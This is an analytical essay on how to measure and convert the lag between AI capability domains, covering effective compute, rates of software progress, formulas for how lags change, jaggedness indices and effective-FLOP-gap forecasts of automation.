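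Suppose that training compute grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, that better methods saved another 0.5 a year, and that the raw gap in training compute is 1.5 orders of magnitude. The raw gap should be divided by the growth in training compute alone, which gives a lag of 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 years. Dividing it by the combined rate would give only a year and a half. Over the three years, better methods saved 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the lag measured with 2023 methods is 3 orders of magnitude. Dividing that figure by the combined rate gives the correct lag, 3 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 3 years.

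### An example with current growth rates

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. For software, the best guess of Epoch AI's Anson Ho in February 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, or one order of magnitude, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. A lag of 1.5 orders of magnitude then corresponds to

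1.5 / (0.7 + 1.0) ≈ 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months.

Assuming that training compute grows 4× or 6× a year changes the answer by less than a month. The answer depends much more on the rate of software progress.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | OOM a year | Months for a lag of 1.5 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.04 | 24 |
| 2× | 0.3 | 18 |
| 6× | 0.8 | 12 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| 50× | 1.7 | 7.5 |
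| 300× | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Ho's interval gives 7.5 to 18 months. The top and bottom rows are the extremes of the published estimates he collected, most of which cover only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2× to 6×.

Converting years to compute is even less precise. In 2025, METR described computer use as about two years behind software and other reasoning domains. At 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, two years is 3.4 orders of magnitude, or 2,500 times as much effective compute. Using Ho's interval, the multiple could be anywhere from 100 to 62,500. Analysts should therefore report a lag measured in years as years, and convert it only when the question is about compute.

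### Why estimates of software progress differ so much

Researchers have to infer the software rate from models whose training compute is often secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first estimates how much capability a model family gains from extra compute. It then subtracts that gain from each model's capability and tracks how fast the remainder rises. On the paper's original capability scale, the remainder rose by 0.297 units a year, while multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. A year of software progress therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimates ranged from 1× to 50× a year, depending on which model families were used to estimate the gain from compute.

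A simpler approach is to choose a capability level and record how the least compute used to reach it falls over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 and found reductions of 16× to 60× a year.

That rate is probably too high for converting a lag between frontier curves. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can take little compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. But a developer can distill a capability only from a model that already has it, and a frontier curve tracks the first model to reach each level.

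Ho himself finds it hard to explain a 10× yearly gain in efficiency by algorithms alone. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would mean a million-fold gain, although the two models are not very different in design. He suspects much of the gain came from better data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports this with a small experiment that trained models on combinations of public data collections and public model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, that is a factor of 44 over six years, or only 1.9× a year. However, the models were tiny and were tested on fairly easy questions, and the experiment left out everything developers do after pretraining. Patel and Han also think that careful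 data selection may matter less for large models.

### When growth rates change

If the growth rate isn't constant, the lag in years is the time over which growth adds up to the compute lag L, counting back from when the lagging domain reaches the level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year until February 2026 and by three a year afterwards. Domain B has a compute lag of 2 orders of magnitude and reaches the level in August 2026. Growth since February accounts for 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the other 0.5 took the six months before that, so the lag is one year. The old rate alone would give two years, and the new rate alone eight months.

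Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, may have started falling faster in 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. An improvement of 0.044 would have taken two years at the old pace and takes about three and a half months at the new one.

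It is unclear whether the new pace will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the old pace was unusually slow and the new one is partly a rebound, so neither is a good rate for converting a lag of several years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The post calls this unlikely but possible, because the test sample was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that.

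General capability improved faster during the years when pretraining loss was barely improving. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, while Epoch AI estimates a pace of 6 points a year for models without reasoning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that the ECI and METR's own capability index do not show the break that appears in the loss data. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output.

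Loss also leaves out a large part of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their attempts at tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 has a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o only 127, although their pretraining loss is about equal.

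*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If pretraining accounts for the rest of the progress, a conversion that counts only pretraining gains would make lags look about twice as long as they are. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

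Growth in training compute is also uneven. In early 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In mid-2026, the largest known training run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. If training compute stopped growing and software still improved 10× a year, a lag of 1.5 orders of magnitude would last 18 months instead of 10.5 months.

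Developers' progress also speeds up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, attributes the 2024 acceleration in the ECI to OpenAI alone and finds a similar break for Anthropic only in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own index but was uncertain about the cause. If one company sets most of the records in a domain, its own growth rate is a better choice than the industry's.

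### Methods that help more at larger scale

Effective compute is simplest when a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the most important methods don't work this way. The paper compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

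The scale at which researchers measure efficiency affects the conversion. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods improved efficiency by a factor of 3.3. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same methods improve it by a factor of only 2.5.

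The larger factor is the right one for converting a lag, because the company did use the new methods at the larger scale. Effective compute therefore rose tenfold that year, or one order of magnitude, so a lag of 1.5 orders of magnitude equals 1.5 years. With the smaller factor, the threefold growth in compute would give a 7.5-fold rise in effective compute, or 0.875 orders of magnitude, and the same lag would appear to last 1.7 years.

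The smaller factor matters if training compute stops growing, because new methods would then bring smaller gains too. Josephson adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Compute growth may slow once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that their length has grown by about 1.4× a year and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027, though developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

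### Methods that help some domains more than others

A method can also improve performance more in one domain than in another. Domain A has already reached the level when the count begins, so only domain B's rate of software progress matters for the conversion. If methods for domain B improve by 2× a year instead of 10×, a lag of 1.5 orders of magnitude takes 18 months to close instead of 10.5 months.

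Domains where a computer can check answers are the most likely to progress faster. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check solutions. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

But automatic checking is not enough on its own. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in four measures of capability. It found none in an index based on WeirdML, even though a computer can score the code that models submit for WeirdML's machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Developers' choice of what to train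 for may therefore matter as much as whether they can check the answers.

Other evidence suggests that rates of progress don't differ greatly between domains. METR's 2025 comparison found that the length of computer-use tasks AI could complete was growing about as fast as the length of software tasks. Developers' focus on benchmarks makes Ho only slightly more sceptical of fast software progress, because models apply what they learn to other tasks to some extent. It is safest to estimate g_A separately for the lagging domain and to use the general rate only if no such estimate exists.

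### Needing more compute or receiving less

A domain can lag because it needs more compute to reach the same level of capability, or because developers have spent less compute on it. With general-purpose models, the same pretraining run serves mathematics, software and computer use, so a lag in one of them usually means that it needs more compute with the data and methods developers currently use.

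However, developers divide their data and reinforcement learning between domains, so even a general-purpose model can receive less training in one of them. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Since the model with the lower general score did better at software engineering, GPT-6 Astra's weakness there probably reflects OpenAI's training choices more than a lack of scale.

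Robotics and biology often use specialised models with their own, smaller training runs. Let D be the number of orders of magnitude by which the largest run in domain B falls short of the run that reached the level in domain A. Domain B then has to make up both differences:

years ≈ (L + D) / (g_C + g_A),

where both growth rates are those of domain B. Epoch AI's 5× a year is for language models, so it can't be assumed for robotics or biology. The ECI doesn't help much either, because Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on it despite being very capable in their own domain.

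As an invented example, suppose robot models need no more compute than language models to reach the same level, so L is 0. The largest robot model was trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so D is 3. If robotics developers increase training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and better methods add the equivalent of another 0.3, they will close the gap in three years. But a company with access to enough chips and robot data could avoid most of that wait by paying for one very large training run.

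Suppose instead that a domain needs a thousand times as much compute and already receives the largest runs, so L is 3 and D is 0. At current rates for language models, the lag is 3 / 1.7 ≈ 1.8 years. This is shorter than in the robotics example, but moving money from other domains would not help much, because the frontier itself has to advance. Plotting the specialised models' scores against their training compute can separate the two causes. If their curve reaches the chosen level at the same compute as the leading domain's curve, the domain lags only because it has received less compute.

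### Far apart in compute and close in years, and the reverse

In OpenAI's GPT-3 models, MMLU lagged three-digit arithmetic by up to 1.1 orders of magnitude of training compute. At the current growth rate of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, that would be about eight months. But OpenAI published the small and large versions of GPT-3 together in 2020, so the lag by publication date was zero. Any jump in scale can move the frontier past several capability thresholds at once.

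The reverse happens when progress stalls between two thresholds. Based on OpenAI's loss data, Don't Worry About the Vase judges that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If two domains depended only on pretraining and their thresholds were 0.2 orders of magnitude apart, GPT-4 could have just reached one in March 2023 and just missed the other. Converting at 1.7 orders of magnitude a year would give a lag of six weeks. But the first OpenAI model to reach the second threshold might have been GPT-4.5 in February 2025, almost two years later.

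## How lags change over time and how to summarise many of them

A measured lag can soon go out of date because both domains keep improving. As in Paprotny's data on countries, the change in the lag over any period equals the calendar years that pass minus the years of the leader's history that the follower covers in that time. When both frontier curves are smooth, this rule can be written as a formula.

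### The rate of change of a lag

By definition, domain B's score today equals domain A's score L years ago:

f_B(t) = f_A(t − L).

Differentiating both sides with respect to time gives f_B′(t) = f_A′(t − L) · (1 − dL/dt), where the prime stands for a rate of change. Solving for the change in the lag gives

dL/dt = 1 − f_B′(t) / f_A′(t − L).

The fraction is B's pace today divided by A's pace when A was at the same level. The lag shrinks only if B now moves faster than A did then. If B stalls, the fraction is zero and the lag grows by one year each year. A's pace today does not affect how fast the lag changes.

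In the invented series for domains A and B, B rose from 50 to 60 during 2025, a pace of 10 points a year. A rose through the same range in the second half of 2022, at 20 points a year. The formula gives 1 − 10/20 = 0.5, which matches the growth in B's lag during 2025, from 2.5 years to three. Real frontier curves rise in steps, so an analyst has to average each pace over several record-setting models.

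Rescaling the scores does not change the result if both domains share the scale, because it multiplies both slopes at a given level by the same number.

METR's 2025 comparison of domains provides a real example. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew by 0.6 doublings a year, while software horizons grew by about three. The lag of self-driving behind software then changes by

1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8 years a year.

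If both rates held for five years, the lag would grow by four years. This assumes that software was already growing by three doublings a year when its horizon was as long as Tesla's is now. At software's average rate since 2019, about 1.7 doublings a year, the lag would grow by 0.65 years each year. The calculation also treats a minute of driving as equivalent to a minute of programming. If a minute of driving were equivalent to ten minutes of programming, the lag would change, but its growth rate would be the same as long as software's pace was similar at both horizon lengths.

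The formula also gives the time B needs to catch up. If B improves r times as fast as A did at the same levels, and r stays above 1, the lag disappears after L / (r − 1) years. A domain that is two years behind and improves 1.5 times as fast catches up in four years, during which it covers six years of A's history.

### When score gaps and lags disagree

The vertical gap changes at the rate f_A′(t) − f_B′(t), the difference between the two domains' current rates of progress, so it can widen while the lag is constant or even shrinking. The first two rows below come from the invented series, and the third is another invented case.

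| Case | A's pace when at B's level | A's pace now | B's pace now | Change in gap (points a year) | Change in lag (years a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2022 | 10 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| During 2025 | 20 | 3 | 10 | −7 | +0.5 |
| A has sped up fourfold | 5 | 20 | 10 | +10 | −1 |

During 2022, B repeated A's progress of two years earlier at the same pace, and the gap in points widened only because A had since sped up. During 2025, the gap narrowed because A slowed near the top of the scale. In the last row, B improves twice as fast as A used to but only half as fast as A does now, so its lag in time shrinks while the gap in points widens.

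The same disagreement arises when task lengths grow exponentially. If AI can complete 100-minute tasks in one domain and two-minute tasks in another, the gap is 98 minutes. After both lengths double, the gap is 196 minutes, but the ratio is still 50. If both domains have always doubled at the same steady rate, the lag is also unchanged.

The gap is how much worse AI is at B than at A today. A manager deciding which work to give to AI this year needs the gap, or better still the two scores. The lag shows how long ago A was at B's present level, and its rate of change shows whether B is moving through A's past levels faster or slower than A did.

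### Adding lags across several domains

When several domains are compared, the leader may depend on the capability level. Suppose AI reaches the novice level in 2020 in domain D and in 2023 in domain E, but reaches the expert level in 2030 in D and in 2026 in E. E is then three years behind D at the novice level and four years ahead at the expert level. A ranking of domains therefore needs a stated level.

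Lags at one level add up. If L_BA(x) is the lag of B behind A at level x, then

L_CA(x) = t_C(x) − t_A(x) = L_CB(x) + L_BA(x).

Five lags behind one reference domain are therefore enough to calculate all 15 lags between six domains, as long as all six have reached the level.

Backward-looking lags at one date do not add up in this way. Suppose that in January 2026 a domain C scores 40 and B is three years behind A. B scored 40 in January 2024, so C is two years behind B. A scored 40 in January 2022, so C is four years behind A, although the other two lags sum to five years.

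The error comes from using B's present lag behind A. C stands where B stood two years ago, and B was then only two years behind A. The correct relation is

L_CA(t) = L_CB(t) + L_BA(t − L_CB(t)),

which gives 2 + 2 = 4 years. Adding today's lags works only if B's lag behind A was the same when B stood at C's present level.

Subtracting one lag from another causes a similar mistake. C lags A by four years, and B lags A by three, but C lags B by two years, not one. The one-year difference is the time A took to get from C's level to B's, and B took two years to make the same progress.

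### Median, maximum and spread

A table of lags behind one leader is often too long to be useful, so analysts need a summary. The lags below are invented and given in years.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (leader) | 0 | 0 |
| Software | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Science questions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Computer use | 2 | 1.5 |
| Robotics | 5 | 5.8 |
| **Median** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Maximum** | 5 | 5.8 |
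| **Standard deviation** | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The median lag halves, which suggests that AI capabilities are becoming more even across domains. The maximum and the standard deviation both rise because robotics falls further behind. The mean is 1.7 years in both months, so it reflects neither change.

The median lag describes a typical domain, but it depends on how the analyst divides work into domains. Splitting software into three domains, each half a year behind, would cut the January 2025 median from one year to half a year. Weighting domains by economic value reduces this problem, though the weights will change as AI changes the economy.

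Such splits do not change the maximum lag if the parts have equal lags. But adding a domain can raise the maximum and never lower it, and measurement errors push it up. Suppose ten domains are all two years behind, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of six months. The largest of the ten estimates will be about 2.8 years on average. The domain furthest behind is also the most likely to be at a level the leader passed before the leader's records begin, in which case the records give only a lower bound on its lag.

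The standard deviation describes how uneven AI is overall, but one extreme domain can largely determine it. In January 2026, robotics accounts for about three-quarters of the variance.

### Other measures of uneven capability

AI researchers often call uneven capability "jaggedness", and most proposed measures of it compare scores at a single date. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) express each score as a number of human standard deviations above or below the human average. They cap these values, for example at three in either direction, so that one superhuman skill cannot dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped values across tasks, so it is zero for a model with the same value on every task.

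The worked example uses two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little in mathematics, to 2.29 above the average, and much more on the puzzles, to 0.47 above. The index fell to 0.91, so by this measure Google's models had become more even.

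Part of that fall may come from the tests' upper limits. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME but only 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1. A model with perfect scores on both would therefore have an index of 0.47 instead of zero, and no measured lead in mathematics could exceed 2.50. The human groups also differ, since people who take the AIME are much better at mathematics than the general public.

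An analyst could turn such a profile into a lag by treating equal distances from the human average as equal levels. Under that assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on the puzzles corresponds to about 2.7 points out of 15 on the AIME. The lag in visual reasoning would be the time since AI first scored that well on the AIME.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses a different weakness of averages, that high scores in some domains can offset low scores in others. It uses generalised means, which penalise low scores more heavily as a parameter p falls. For invented scores of 90 and 10 in two domains, the ordinary average (p = 1) is 50, the geometric mean (p = 0) is 30 and the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 18. For a model that scores 50 in both domains, all three are 50. The paper applies these means to existing scores for ten cognitive domains and finds that current models' overall scores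 are far below their ordinary averages when low scores are penalised more heavily. It recommends combining the results over a range of p into a single number.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) keeps a separate result for each of ten cognitive faculties, comparing a system with a sample of people on each. It also describes hypothetical systems that beat the human median, or reach the 99th percentile, on all ten. Whether a system meets such a standard depends entirely on its weakest faculty, as the maximum lag does. Because scores vary when a system repeats a task, the paper also recommends that evaluators report the uncertainty of each estimate.

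A profile is useful only if its shape is reasonably stable. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) measures this stability with an index based on the correlation between a model's scores across domains before and after a change in conditions. It suggests treating a value of 0.85 or more as robust. If all of a model's scores fall by half, the correlation is still perfect because their proportions don't change, so the index needs a separate measure of the change in level.

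These measures are more useful than lags for describing one model today, and they work even when the leading domain has no historical record. However, none of them shows whether a weak domain is months or decades behind.

### The effective FLOP gap

Forecasters have used a compute lag to estimate how quickly AI might go from automating some work to automating all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, calls this lag the effective FLOP gap. It is the difference, in orders of magnitude, between the effective compute needed to train an AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the effective compute needed to train one that can perform all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

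Davidson's best guess was 4 OOM, with anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence came from several rough comparisons:

- OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which is about 5 OOM.
- Extrapolated scaling trends suggested that language models would solve some benchmarks about 4 OOM before others. Davidson expected a larger gap for the economy because its tasks vary more.
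- Differences in brain size and ability among people suggested only 1 to 2 OOM, by an extrapolation that Davidson called heroic.
- If the easiest 20% of tasks needed training on problems that take seconds, and the hardest needed problems that take months, the gap would be more than 5 OOM.

Davidson first converted the gap into years by assuming that only human investment drives progress. Effective compute would then grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years. In the full model, AI also speeds up research and economic growth as it automates more tasks. Crossing the gap took five years under the best-guess assumptions, and the median over many combinations of assumptions was three years.

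Effective compute has since grown much faster than 0.5 OOM a year. At the recent rate for language models, about 1.7 OOM a year, 4 OOM takes 2.4 years, or less if growth accelerates further. The range of 1 to 8 OOM corresponds to seven months to almost five years.

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) adopted the idea. By default, AI can automate 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, and this share stays constant until effective compute reaches a threshold. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP. The default gap between the threshold and full automation is 55% of the distance, on a log scale, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) to full automation. This gap is about 6 OOM, two more than Davidson's estimate, and each OOM within it automates about 15% of all tasks. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence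 for the size of the gap. The linear relationship also doesn't account for differences between kinds of work, such as cognitive and manual tasks.

The forecasts changed mainly because of faster progress. According to the forecasting group AI Futures (2025), Davidson's model originally predicted AI capable of all cognitive tasks in 2040. Updating it for faster growth in compute and better algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's default settings give 2034. AI Futures itself estimates the compute needed to fully automate coding by extrapolating METR's software time horizons, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the human brain.

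METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) drops the assumption that automation ever reaches 100%. Its author, Thomas Kwa, models the share f of AI research and development that AI can automate as

f = σ(v[ln E − ln E₅₀]),

where σ is the familiar S-shaped function, E is effective compute and E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can automate half the work. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 20% to 99% then takes between 3.9 and 10.9 OOM. Each further tenfold cut in the remaining work, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes another 1.5 to 4.2 OOM. The gap between 20% and 100% is infinite in this model, so its size depends on how close to complete automation has to be.

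### Why the last domain can set the date

If a job requires several skills at a given level, AI can do all of it only when the slowest domain reaches that level. That date is when the leading domain reaches the level, plus the largest lag. Suppose mathematics reaches the required level in January 2028, and the lags at that level equal the January 2026 figures in the invented table. Software, science questions and computer use would all reach it by mid-2029, but robotics would not until late 2033. AI could not do all of a job that requires robotics before then, even if the other domains progressed faster.

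METR therefore considers it especially important to identify the skills that are hardest for AI and to measure how fast each is improving. Kwa makes the same point with a model that uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, nearly all the remaining time goes to the tasks that AI cannot do, and the work speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). Automating 90% of the work makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast.

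The median lag, weighted by economic value, is a better guide than the maximum to when AI will begin to have large effects. Davidson estimates that automating half of all tasks would increase economic output two- to eightfold, partly because people could move to the other half. A domain that most jobs don't need, or that people can easily handle themselves, may lag far behind without delaying much else.

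### Whether lagging domains repeat the leader's path

A backward-looking lag can serve as a forecast only if we assume that the lagging domain will repeat the leader's past progress. If computer use is two years behind software and repeats software's progress, it will reach software's present level in two years.

Progress in computer use since 2025 gives this assumption some support. Estimates of its lag behind software between March 2025 and August 2026 range from just over a year and a half to three years. These estimates are too uncertain to show a trend, but they are consistent with a constant lag. In its 2025 study, METR also found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. Domains plausibly follow similar paths because the same advances in training general-purpose models can help many of them.

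Chess is a counterexample. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu which suggests that chess programs already had time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, though the conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative. AI did not reach a one-hour horizon on software tasks until about 2025, more than 30 years later, and it did so with general methods quite unlike those of the chess programs.

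In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown, gives several reasons why the domains where AI now lags may not follow the path of mathematics and software. One is that work such as business strategy lacks automatic checks. Another is that some work depends on context that is hard to give to a model. A model can read a codebase in full, but a colleague of Toner's who manages university grants has to know which official documents are out of date and whom to call about an exception. Some work also faces opponents who try to make the AI fail, and some requires hands-on experience, such as building and adjusting laboratory equipment.

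A domain's lag can be longer if it requires higher reliability. Ho estimates that a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon roughly 100 times shorter at 99%. Closing that gap would take 6.6 doublings of the horizon, or more than two years at four months per doubling. A domain that needs 99% reliability could therefore become usable two years after one that tolerates frequent failures, even if AI were equally capable in both. The estimate is rough because it extends a fitted curve far beyond where METR has good data.

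A lagging domain can also improve faster than the leader did at the same level, because it benefits from methods that did not exist then. In a comment on Ho's post, Kwa predicted that benchmarks closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates, which differs from assuming that the follower repeats the leader's path. Suppose software horizons doubled every seven months when they were at the lagging domain's present level, and both domains now double every four months. The lag then shrinks by 0.75 years each year (1 − 7/4 = −0.75).

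For a forecast, it is therefore safer to measure the follower's pace over the last year or two, relative to the leader's pace when it was at the same level, than to assume the two are equal. Computer use is now where software was two years ago. If it advances at 0.8 to 1.25 times software's pace over those two years, it will reach software's present level in 1.6 to 2.5 years.

Even a well-measured ratio could change abruptly if AI automates AI research. Many people expect the automated researchers to then fix whatever AI is still bad at, which would shorten every lag, and Toner accepts that they may be right. But domains where results take years to appear could remain behind for longer, because automated researchers would still need feedback from the world.
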